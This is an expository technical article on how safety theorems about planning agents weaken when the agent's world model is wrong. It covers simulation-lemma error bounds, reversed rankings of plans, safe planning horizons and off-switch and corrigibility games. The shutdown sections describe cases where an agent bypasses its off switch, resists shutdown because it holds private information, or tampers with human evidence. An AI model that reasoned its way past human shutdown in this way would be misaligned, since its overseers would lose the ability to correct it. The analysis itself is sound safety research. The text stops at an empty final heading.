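# How Much a Safety Proof About a Planning Agent Survives When Its World Model Is Wrong

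## What a safety proof about a planning agent says

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting and comparing their results. It makes these predictions using a world model, which describes how its environment responds to its actions. Engineers write some world models by hand, as equations of motion or the rules of a game, and create others by training a neural network on records of past actions and their results.

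Researchers have proved many safety theorems about planning agents. Some show that the agent will let its operators switch it off, some that it will avoid dangerous states, and some that maximizing the reward its designers wrote down will lead it to do what they wanted. Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs of this general kind for the most capable systems. Each theorem is about an agent in a mathematically defined environment, but a real robot or deployed program acts outside that environment. How much of the guarantee carries over depends on what the proof assumed about the environment.

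### States, actions and plans

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the ways the environment can be), a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the current state must include anything from the past that still matters.

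A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Fixing the policy removes all choices and reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with known probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) equates verifying a policy with computing its value on this chain. That value may be an expected reward or the probability of ever reaching some set of states.

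Planning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The standard method, value iteration, starts by giving every state the value zero and then repeats one update:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Each round of planning updates a state's value to the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the states that might follow. After enough rounds the values settle, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. Every round multiplies by the transition function P again, so one wrong entry in P can distort the value of any state from which the agent might reach the state where the error occurs.

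The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The book also treats 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. On that reading, the agent looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second.

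Real agents rarely observe the whole state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives incomplete or noisy observations and plans over a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. Partial observability is a different problem from a wrong model, because the agent in a POMDP theorem has exactly the right probabilities for how states lead to other states and to observations, even though it does not know which state it is in.

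Theorists often measure how far a world model is from reality by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will drift left with probability 0.2, go straight with 0.7 and drift right with 0.1, while the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The distance is 0.1, the largest disagreement about any event. The measure treats all events alike. A model that puts the chance of a rare accident at 0.001 when the truth is 0.002 is off by exactly as much as one that puts the chance of heads at 0.500 when the truth is 0.501, even though the accidents happen twice as often as predicted.

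### The conditional form of the guarantee

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The verifier outputs yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the same relation as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M, placed in the environment E, satisfies the property P. Wing adds that verification requires assuming that E and P are correct.

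In work on planning agents the letter M usually stands for the environment, and the typical theorem then has this shape:

If the environment is M, then an agent that plans optimally in M has property P.

In a stronger theorem, P holds for every model in a class, not just for M. The class may be as broad as all finite MDPs, or it may contain only models near some estimate, as in a robust MDP, where each policy is evaluated under the worst transition function in a set. A broader class makes the theorem harder to prove but is more likely to include the real environment.

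In the basic version of the theorem, M is both the model the agent plans with and the environment it acts in. In a deployed system, the model and the environment are separate, and nothing in the mathematics guarantees that they match.

Suppose a robot has to walk 50 steps across a room. Its world model has two states, upright and fallen. In the model, an upright robot has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step, and a fallen robot stays down. The designers require the risk of a fall during the walk to be below 5%. The risk over n+1 steps is 0.001 plus 0.999 times the risk over n steps, so the risk over n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 50 steps that is about 4.9%, so the designers have proved their requirement.

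Now suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.002 per step. The risk over 50 steps becomes 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5%, nearly twice the limit. The proof is still valid, and a proof checker would still accept it. But its premise, a fall chance of 0.001 per step, is false, so the theorem does not apply to this robot.

A conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. If the true chance were 0.0005, the model's premise would still be false, but the risk would be only 2.5%. The practical concern is how far the premise can move before the conclusion fails, which here is hardly at all. The requirement holds only while the chance per step stays below about 0.001025, so the model can understate the danger by only about 2.5% of its own figure. It would take roughly four million recorded steps to establish by testing alone, at the usual 95% confidence, that a robot with a true chance of exactly 0.001 is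 below that limit. If the designers had asked only for a risk below 10%, their conclusion would have held even with the chance doubled.

Seshia and colleagues explain that verification engineers have traditionally created this kind of slack by letting the environment model include more behavior than the real environment can produce, so that the proof also covers the real environment. This works for device drivers and for the protocols that keep processor caches consistent, where the boundary between system and environment is clear. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they argue, such a broad model would produce so many spurious failures that verification would be useless in practice.

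### Corrigibility, constraints and reward

The property P differs from theorem to theorem, and each kind of property leans on the transition function in its own way.

Corrigibility is the property of accepting shutdown and correction without resisting, evading or provoking them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent shuts down when asked. It does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and it does not try to get the button pressed. Any successors it builds also respect shutdown commands, and it otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. Researchers do not fully agree on the list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from a narrower version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which keeps only the demands about the button. The paper then drops the ban on causing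 shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request.

Nayebi's basic theorem has exactly this conditional form. In a one-round game, an assistant can act at once and bypass its off switch, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts, with deference to the human weighted most and ordinary usefulness least. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the assistant waits for approval under every optimal policy. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) contains another theorem of this type, which gives a recipe for turning any goal from a broad class into a corrigible one. The recipe works for MDPs, and also for POMDPs in which the agent can fully observe its goal.

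In Nayebi's setup, the off switch counts as working in a given state if waiting and then receiving an "off" command leads to a shutdown state. The transition function determines whether it does, so an agent with a wrong transition function could preserve a switch that works in its model but not in reality.

Constraint satisfaction covers requirements about states to avoid or costs to limit, as with the falling robot. Classical methods from control theory compute whether a system can still avoid failure, but *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that they typically assume a known model of the dynamics and a well-specified set of failure states. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes limits on expected total cost, limits on the probability of an event, and rules that must hold at every step or in every run. A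 robot allowed one unit of damage per run on average complies if it causes a hundred units in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest, but it would violate the same limit applied to every run.

A reward guarantee establishes that an agent that optimizes the reward its designers wrote down, or learned from human feedback, also serves the reward they intended. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a way to see where the world model enters the analysis. It splits an MDP into an environment, which is everything except the reward, and a task, which is everything except the transition function. A policy's expected return is then the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it.

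Two things can go wrong with that sum. Two rewards in the same environment may rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, which is reward hacking. Two transition functions can cause the same kind of reversal when the task is fixed. This is model exploitation, where the plan that looks better in the model does worse in reality than the plan the agent rejected. Visit counts depend on the transition function, so a proof that two rewards agree is a proof about a particular environment. For example, a cleaning robot might earn reward for dust collected when its owner wants a clean floor. If the robot cannot empty its own bin, collecting more dust roughly means a cleaner floor. If it can tip the dust out and collect it again, it can earn more reward without making the floor cleaner, even though neither reward has changed.

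### How a world model can be wrong

A difference between the world model and the real environment counts as misspecification only if it affects the guarantee. For example, the 4.9% figure for the falling robot would still hold if the robot's model had the color of every wall wrong.

In the mildest case, the model has the right states and actions but inaccurate probabilities. For example, it might give a fall a probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.002. Suilen and colleagues call the assumption of precisely known probabilities "often prohibitive in practice", since people usually have to estimate them from samples, which introduces statistical error. Collecting more data from the same environment reduces this error.

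More data of the same kind does not help if the model lacks a variable. Suppose half the rooms have wet floors, the robot falls with chance 0.002 per step on those and never falls on dry ones, and the model has no variable for wetness. Fitted to all the rooms together, the model estimates a chance of 0.001 per step, which is correct on average. Across randomly chosen rooms the risk per walk is 4.8%, which meets the requirement, but in any given wet room it is 9.5%. A planner can make this worse if the shortest route always runs down a wet corridor. The agent will take that route every time, because in its model the corridor is as safe as anywhere else. Learned models are prone to such gaps because they compress what they observe. Wang and colleagues note that a compressed state may keep enough information to predict average reward but lose what is needed to predict a hazard.

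A world model can lack causal links even when it includes every variable. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that poor visibility correlates with collisions. A safety argument depends on how the danger changes when visibility itself gets worse, which a correlation does not establish. This matters especially for planners, because each action they choose is an intervention. If the robots in the training records always slowed down on wet floors, and therefore seldom fell there, a model that learns the correlation will rate wet floors as safe, and nothing in the model will make a planner that relies on it slow down.

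A model can also be accurate when training ends and wrong afterwards. Cao and Bansal trained a world model for a simulated car on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5. The car covered more ground per step than the model predicted, and existing safety filters, which override actions that look dangerous, failed to keep it from colliding with an obstacle. One of these filters treats disagreement among an ensemble of predictors as a warning. The disagreement stayed low everywhere, including in the slippery zone, because all the predictors had learned from the same runs without slipping. A model's predictions can also become wrong while the environment stays the same. Wang and colleagues distinguish a change in the environment from a shift caused by the agent's own policy, when optimization leads the agent into situations that the training data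 never covered.

The hardest case is when none of the models considered matches the true environment. Designers often start with a set of candidate models and use evidence to choose among them. This method assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the candidates. Suppose the robot's designers allow for any constant chance of falling between 0 and 0.01 per step, but a motor actually heats up as the robot walks, so the chance is zero for the first 40 steps and 0.01 at each of the last ten. Trials of 20 steps will never show a fall, and the zero-risk candidate will fit the results best, although the risk over the full walk is 9.6%. Adding the motor's temperature to the state would fix the model, but the designers would have to think of it first, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter to a car in city traffic.

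### A wrong model or a wrong requirement

Some failures that look like misspecification have nothing to do with the world model. In their survey, Wang and colleagues separate two mistakes that can cause the same accident. In one, the hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint the agent uses to judge its plans, so even perfect predictions would not help. In the other, the designers specified the hazard, but the model's predictions understate it. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest point at which something relevant to safety went wrong. They would blame the data if missing data led to a bad prediction, then an optimistic ranking and finally a violation, but would blame the planning if the prediction was sound and the planner ignored a known risk. They concede that the cause cannot always be identified, and a collision alone does not reveal it.

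The falling robot can also fail because its requirement is wrong. Suppose the model is exactly right this time, the true chance of a fall is 0.001 per step, and the robot makes its 50-step walk every day for thirty days. Each walk meets the 5% limit, but the chance of at least one fall in the month is 78%. If the owner cared about the month, the designers proved the wrong thing, and improving the world model won't fix it. A requirement that covers falls but not bumping into people has the same problem.

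It can be hard to tell which of the two errors a published theorem tolerates. Nayebi proves an approximate version of the corrigibility result in which the probability of failure is at most a constant times (control error + 4 × model error). "Model error" here means the gap between the learned utilities and the true ones, not an error in the world model, and control error is the shortfall of an imperfect planner. The bound has no term for a mistake about how the environment responds to actions.

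## Theorems on how model error grows over a plan

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), Kearns and Singh proved a bound that does cover mistakes about the environment's responses, though it concerns the value of a plan and not corrigibility. They needed it for an algorithm that builds a model while it acts and plans with what it has learned so far. Their "simulation lemma" shows that if every transition probability and reward in a model is close enough to the truth, any policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in the real environment.

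### The simulation lemma

Suppose a real environment has transition function P and a world model of it has transition function P̂. They share states, actions and rewards, and every reward is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the total variation distance between P and P̂ is at most δ for every state and action. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step would collect 1 + γ + γ² + … = h, so every value lies between 0 and h.

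Now fix one policy and compare its value V(s) in reality with its value V̂(s) in the model. The first reward is the same in both, so the whole gap comes from what happens next. Writing P(s′) for the chance of moving to s′ under the policy, the gap splits into two sums:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of a single wrong prediction. The model puts at most δ of the probability on the wrong next states, and mistaking one state for another can't cost more than h, so this sum is at most δh. The second sum is the same gap one step later, averaged over the states the model predicts. If G is the largest gap at any state, then

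G ≤ γδh + γG, and therefore G ≤ γδh/(1−γ) = δh(h−1).

The bound grows roughly quadratically in h because the model can make a new mistake at every step, and each mistake can affect everything that follows it. Part of this growth occurs only because longer plans have larger returns. As a share of the largest possible return, the bound is δ(h−1), which grows linearly.

With δ = 0.01 and h = 11, the model's estimate can be off by at most 1.1, out of a possible 11. With the same δ and h = 101, the bound is 101, which is the largest possible return, so it rules nothing out. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces this weakness to the recursion, which adds an error of δ at every step, even after the model has misplaced most of the probability, so the total misplaced probability eventually exceeds 1.

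Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. At each step the distributions keep at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap they had before, so after t steps they still share at least (1−δ)ᵗ. Only the remainder can contribute to the gap. Adding up the discounted remainders gives

G ≤ h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

For δ = 0.01, this bound is 1 at h = 11 and 50.5 at h = 101. A two-state example reaches the bound, so no smaller one holds in general. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, but in the model it has probability δ per step of moving to a state with reward 0. The model's error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ).

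Both versions compare one policy across two environments, but a planner chooses the policy that is best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that this policy's real return falls short of the best achievable return by at most 2G. The policy that is best in reality scores at most G lower in the model. The planner's policy scores at least as well in the model as that one does, and it loses at most G when the agent carries it out in reality.

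### The probability of breaking a constraint

A constraint such as "do not fall within k steps" concerns an event that either happens or doesn't. Its probability never exceeds 1, however long the plan, so one of the two factors of h disappears. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that a one-step error of δ changes the probability of any event over k steps by at most

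1 − (1−δ)ᵏ ≤ kδ,

and that no smaller bound holds in general. The falling robot came close to it, since its bound was 4.9 percentage points and the real risk exceeded the prediction by 4.6.

To use the result, a designer adds kδ to the risk the model predicts and checks the sum against the limit. The model has to be very accurate to pass this check. For a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps, δ has to be below 0.00001 even if the model predicts no risk. Research on shields, which block actions the model rates as too dangerous, uses the same arithmetic. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires a one-step error of at most ε/n in every state to estimate an n-step risk to within ε. *RECREG* (2026) has a matching condition for every state-action pair.

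Without a time limit this bound is useless, because it approaches 1 as k grows. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, give an example in which an arbitrarily small one-step error separates a system that certainly reaches some state from one that never does. Similarly, a robot that never falls in its model but has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each real step will fall with probability 1 if it walks forever. If the model is right about which states make the event impossible, the error can still be bounded by δ times the expected number of steps until the event happens or becomes impossible. For example, if a delivery takes 200 steps on average and the robot can't fall once it has finished, a δ of 0.0001 changes the risk of a fall by at most 2 percentage points.

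### Reversed rankings

The simulation lemma limits how far a predicted return can be off, but a planner uses returns only to compare plans. An error that shifts every return by the same amount does no harm, while a much smaller one may swap two plans, which is model exploitation. In the formal definition from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, two transition functions with expected returns J and Ĵ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

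J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A transition function is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same return under it, and two transition functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The paper's main theorem is that two transition functions form an exploitable pair whenever neither is trivial and they are not equivalent, provided the policy set contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set contains some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

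A model that gets the best policy right can still rank two nearly optimal policies in the wrong order if it misjudges how much return is lost in one situation relative to another. Suppose a courier robot uses two corridors, and the best policy takes the safe action in both, in reality and in the model. Always taking the risky action in corridor A would lower return by 2 units in reality but by 3 in the model, which overstates the chance of getting stuck there. In corridor B, it would lower return by 2.5 units in both reality and the model. A policy that takes the risky action 1% of the time in A therefore loses about 0.02 units in reality and 0.03 in the model, while one that does so 1% of the time in B loses about 0.025 in both. The first policy is better in reality, but the model ranks the second higher.

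The proof generalizes this. At any policy, one direction of change raises the real return fastest and one raises the modeled return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. The harder case is when the directions agree at every policy in the open set. A policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behavior in any small region determines its behavior everywhere. The directions must then agree for all policies, so the two transition functions rank every policy identically, which makes them equivalent.

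The theorem implies that reversals also occur among policies a sensible planner would consider. The policies whose return is within some margin of the best contain an open set, however small the margin, and so do the policies that are almost deterministic.

A finite MDP has only finitely many exactly deterministic policies, so the theorem does not apply to a planner that considers only those. Value iteration always returns such a policy. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any reward function on a finite set of policies has a proxy that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by scoring two of them as tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to that result and shows that the result has no counterpart for transition functions.

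The counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, one earns it in only one state, and one never earns it. Every possible transition function ranks them in that order, so even a badly wrong model is equivalent to reality in how it ranks them. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but the paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies might have one. A short list of policies does not by itself prevent reversed rankings. With only two policies, a model that does not score them as tied ranks them either correctly or backwards.

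The simulation lemma limits the error in each predicted return to at most G, so if two predicted returns differ by more than 2G, the true returns are in the same order.

### The safe horizon

Since exact agreement is nearly impossible, the paper relaxes its definition. Two transition functions are ε-exploitable if they reverse some pair of policies and the difference in return exceeds ε on both sides. Suppose π is better by more than ε in reality and π′ is better by more than ε in the model. The errors in the two predicted returns must then add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most G, so a reversal of this size requires G > ε. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest effective horizon at which no such reversal can occur:

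H(ε, δ) = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerated reversal of 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula shrinks to 1 + 1/√δ.

| One-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerating 0.1 | Safe horizon, tolerating 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 |
| 0.000001 | 317 | 1,001 |

A model a hundred times more accurate allows planning about ten times further ahead. For a controller that acts ten times a second, a horizon of 11 steps lasts 1.1 seconds and one of 101 steps lasts about ten seconds. For that controller to have an effective horizon of one hour, the model's one-step error would have to be below one in a billion. Sampling error generally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so under this bound, planning ten times further ahead takes about 10,000 times as much data for each state and action.

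These figures depend on keeping the tolerance fixed while returns grow with the horizon. If a designer can instead accept reversals worth 10% of the largest possible return, the horizon is about 12 at δ = 0.01, hardly longer than before, but about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001. A fixed tolerance is appropriate when one step's worth of harm matters equally in short and long plans.

The formula is exact in the sense that some pair of transition functions fails at any longer horizon. In the paper's example, one action keeps the agent in the rewarding state, the other makes it leave with probability δ, and the model has the two actions swapped.

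### What a reversal costs

The exploitation theorem proves that the policy set contains a reversed pair, but not that the planner will choose the worse policy in that pair. The courier's model reverses two slightly careless policies, but the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, so a planner that finds it loses nothing.

The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the loss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates the largest reversals for a few pairs of transition functions in a three-state environment with an effective horizon of 10, using policies that behave the same way in every state. One pair, at a total variation distance of 0.81, never reversed two policies by more than 0.66, although the bound for that distance is 8.79. Another pair was closer together, at 0.64, but produced a reversal of 4.35. A third pair, at 0.14, produced no reversal. These examples,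 two of which were found by computer search, don't show what is typical, but they do show that the distance between two models is a poor guide to the harm caused by using one in place of the other.

A planner can lose more than the tolerance even within the safe horizon. Suppose an agent with an effective horizon of 11 earns 1 per step until it falls. Plan A never leads to a fall in reality, but in the model it has a fall chance of 0.01 per step. Plan B has a fall chance of 0.0199 per step in reality and 0.0099 in the model. Both errors are within δ = 0.01, for which 11 is a safe horizon at a tolerance of 1. In the model, plan A is worth 10.00 and plan B 10.01, so the planner picks B. In reality, A is worth 11 and B only 9.17, so the planner loses 1.83. This does not count as a violation, because the definition ignores reversals between plans whose values differ only slightly in the model.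 The loss can be at most 2G, which is 2 here.

### Average accuracy and worst-case error

In all these bounds, δ is the largest one-step error over every state and action, but engineers usually report an average. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the mean total variation distance between the true and estimated transition probabilities. The mean is a sensible measure of whether the model is improving, but it can fall steadily while the estimate for some rarely visited state stays as wrong as it was at the start.

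Using the mean error instead of the largest error can make the safe horizon look far too long. Suppose a model has 1,000 pairs of state and action, predicts 999 of them perfectly and is off by 0.5 on the last. Its mean error is 0.0005, which the formula would turn into a safe horizon of about 46 steps for a tolerance of 1. The correct horizon, calculated from the largest error, is 2.4 steps.

An exact version of the simulation lemma explains when an average would be good enough. Jamieson, in a 2026 University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning, writes the error in a policy's value as an equation instead of a bound:

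Q − Q̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V

Here Q and Q̂ are the values of taking a given action and then following the policy, in reality and in the model. The inverse matrix gives the discounted number of times the policy visits each state and action in the model. The error in value is therefore a sum of one-step errors, each multiplied by how often the plan visits that state and action. An average one-step error can be used to estimate this sum if it is weighted by the plan's visits. A test set is instead weighted by the visits of the policy that collected the data, and the planner may choose a plan that visits other states. If one bad prediction makes a state look better than it is, the best plan in the model may spend most of its time in that state.

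A worst-case figure requires enough data on every state and action. Jamieson's lecture assumes a simulator that can produce any number of samples from any state and action, which nobody has for the physical world. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires enough trials only of the actions that the policy has a non-negligible chance of taking from each state, and it suggests that accuracy may matter only in the states relevant to safety. But a careful operator will have the least data on those states.

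Kearns and Singh addressed this problem for reward. Their algorithm counts a state as "known" only after trying each action there many times, and it merges all other states into one that gives no reward. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so a policy collects at least as much in the full environment as in its known part. They then prove that the agent can always either collect a nearly optimal return without leaving the known states or find a policy with a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state soon. Repeating this yields a good policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The drawback for safety is that the agent learns about dangerous states by visiting them. For example, a robot that must try every action many times at the top of a staircase will probably fall before it has an accurate model of the staircase.

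### Planning less far ahead

A designer who can't improve the data can shorten the planning horizon instead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate two discount factors that most analyses treat as one. The evaluation discount factor expresses how much the designer cares about the future, and the planning discount factor is the one the algorithm uses to plan. When the model is inaccurate, lowering the planning discount factor, which shortens the horizon, can give better results even when they are judged by the evaluation discount factor.

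Their explanation is overfitting. With a discount factor of zero, the planner takes the highest immediate reward, so (barring ties) the same policy is optimal whatever the transition function. As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal under at least one transition function. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies do so once the discount factor is high enough. With more candidate policies, the planner is more likely to pick one that scores well because of noise in the data.

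For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the planner's loss has two terms, which depend on the effective horizon the designer cares about, h*, and the one the planner uses, h. Shortening the horizon adds at most h* − h to the loss. Using the wrong model adds at most 2h² times a sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per state and action and grows slowly with the number of candidate policies. Increasing h reduces the first term but raises the second, so the best h usually lies between the extremes and increases as data accumulates.

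Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. They estimated models from between 5 and 50 short trajectories, planned with a range of discount factors, and evaluated the results with a discount factor of 0.99, which is an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. Random environments probably favor short horizons, since the effects of an early action fade quickly in them. A second test used a larger problem with an accurate simulator, where the planner's model was inaccurate only because it sampled a limited number of possible futures. The best planning depth also grew with the number of samples.

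A single horizon for the whole environment is crude if the model is more accurate in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a horizon for each state using a learned estimate of the largest error that accumulates nearby, and reports more efficient learning than its baselines. A short horizon can lose value even when the model is accurate. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study which features of the rewards and dynamics limit this loss.

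That loss may be the larger problem for safety. The safe-horizon theorem covers returns discounted at the short horizon. If a designer's true horizon is 100 steps and the agent plans with a horizon of 11, the worst-case loss from the shortening alone is 89. A car traveling at 30 meters per second that brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs 4.3 seconds to stop. If its controller acts ten times a second with an effective horizon of 11 steps, discounting reduces the weight of a collision 4.3 seconds ahead to less than 2% of its full value.

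## Theorems on accepting shutdown and correction

An error in an agent's world model can leave its return almost unchanged and still determine whether it lets its operators switch it off. Bounds on return are therefore a poor guide to corrigibility, and researchers have proved separate theorems about it. Some show that an agent will defer to its operators because of what it believes about them, so the guarantee can fail when those beliefs are wrong. Others apply to planners designed so that the prospect of shutdown can't affect their choices, whatever the world model predicts. This second kind of guarantee holds under any error in the model, but it covers only some of the ways operators can lose the ability to switch the agent off.

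### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The human can tell whether U is positive or negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's only goal is the human's, so it picks the option with the highest expected value for the human.

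A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting then yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is never worse than the other two options. The theorem is that waiting is always optimal for a robot facing a rational human, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot doesn't need an accurate estimate of U. Even a robot that is 99.9% sure its action is good still waits, because a rational human will let a good action proceed.

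To have a reason to keep its off switch, the robot must treat the human's decision as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reason disappears if the robot's world model instead has the human press the switch at random, with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on U. Waiting then amounts to choosing randomly between acting and switching off, which can't have higher expected utility than the better of the two.

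Real humans also make mistakes, and the robot has to estimate how often. Suppose U is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the robot thinks the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting gains 1 if the action is good and the human is right, and loses 1 if the action is bad and the human is wrong:

value of waiting = p(1−e) − (1−p)e = p − e

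Acting at once is worth p − (1−p) = 2p − 1. When p is above one half, the robot therefore waits only if e is at most 1 − p.

If p = 0.95, the limit on e is 0.05. If the human errs 1% of the time and the robot knows this, waiting is worth 0.94 and acting 0.90, so the robot waits. If the robot instead believes the error rate is 6%, waiting appears to be worth 0.89, so it bypasses the switch. Its model of the human is off by 0.05 in total variation distance. The mistake lowers the expected return only from 0.94 to 0.90, but harmful actions go ahead 5% of the time instead of 0.05%.

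The robot in this example keeps deferring as long as it overestimates the human's error rate by no more than 0.04. A more confident robot has a smaller margin for error. At p = 0.999, it stops deferring if it thinks the human errs once in 500 decisions. Learning about U can therefore remove the robot's incentive to defer, even if everything it learns is true.

If the robot underestimates how often the human errs, the human can still shut it down. For example, a robot that thinks the human never errs will still wait when the real error rate is 30%. The human does lose some value (waiting is really worth 0.65).

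For a robot deciding whether to wait for human approval, believing that the human is too cautious is also much more dangerous than believing that the human misses bad actions. Let f be the believed chance that the human stops a good action and m the believed chance that the human allows a bad one. The robot then waits if pf ≤ (1−p)(1−m). At p = 0.95, a robot will bypass the switch if it thinks the human catches every bad action but also stops 6% of good ones. It will still wait if it thinks the human allows half of the bad actions, provided it also thinks the human never stops a good one.

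### What the agent needs to believe about people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, the robot strictly prefers to wait when

σ² · E[π′(U)] > |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here a correction means the human overrules the robot's best guess. The left side is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how closely the human's decisions follow U. The right side is the loss in U if corrections happened at random. As the robot becomes certain, the left side shrinks to zero, but the right side does so only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five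 statistics.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the agent relies on its own world model to judge whether its operator is more like the toddler or a competent adult.

A designer could try to make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Another option is to choose the robot's beliefs about people. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents and shows that, in particular cases, designers can induce corrigibility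 by giving the agents specific beliefs about the human's rationality and about which game they are playing. These beliefs have to stay fixed, but an agent that keeps learning may revise them after watching its operator make mistakes.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the agent observe different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. The e ≤ 1 − p condition would suggest this, since a perfectly rational human who can't see what the agent sees will make decisions that look like errors to the agent. Nayebi highlights that giving the human more information can also make the agent less willing to wait. This can happen because the decision to wait itself conveys information.

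All of this assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn U, and then decide for itself whether to continue. Nayebi, in slides for a January 2026 workshop, adds that an agent uncertain about what people want has an incentive to tamper with the evidence, for example by drugging people so they report being satisfied.

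### Errors outside the agent's uncertainty

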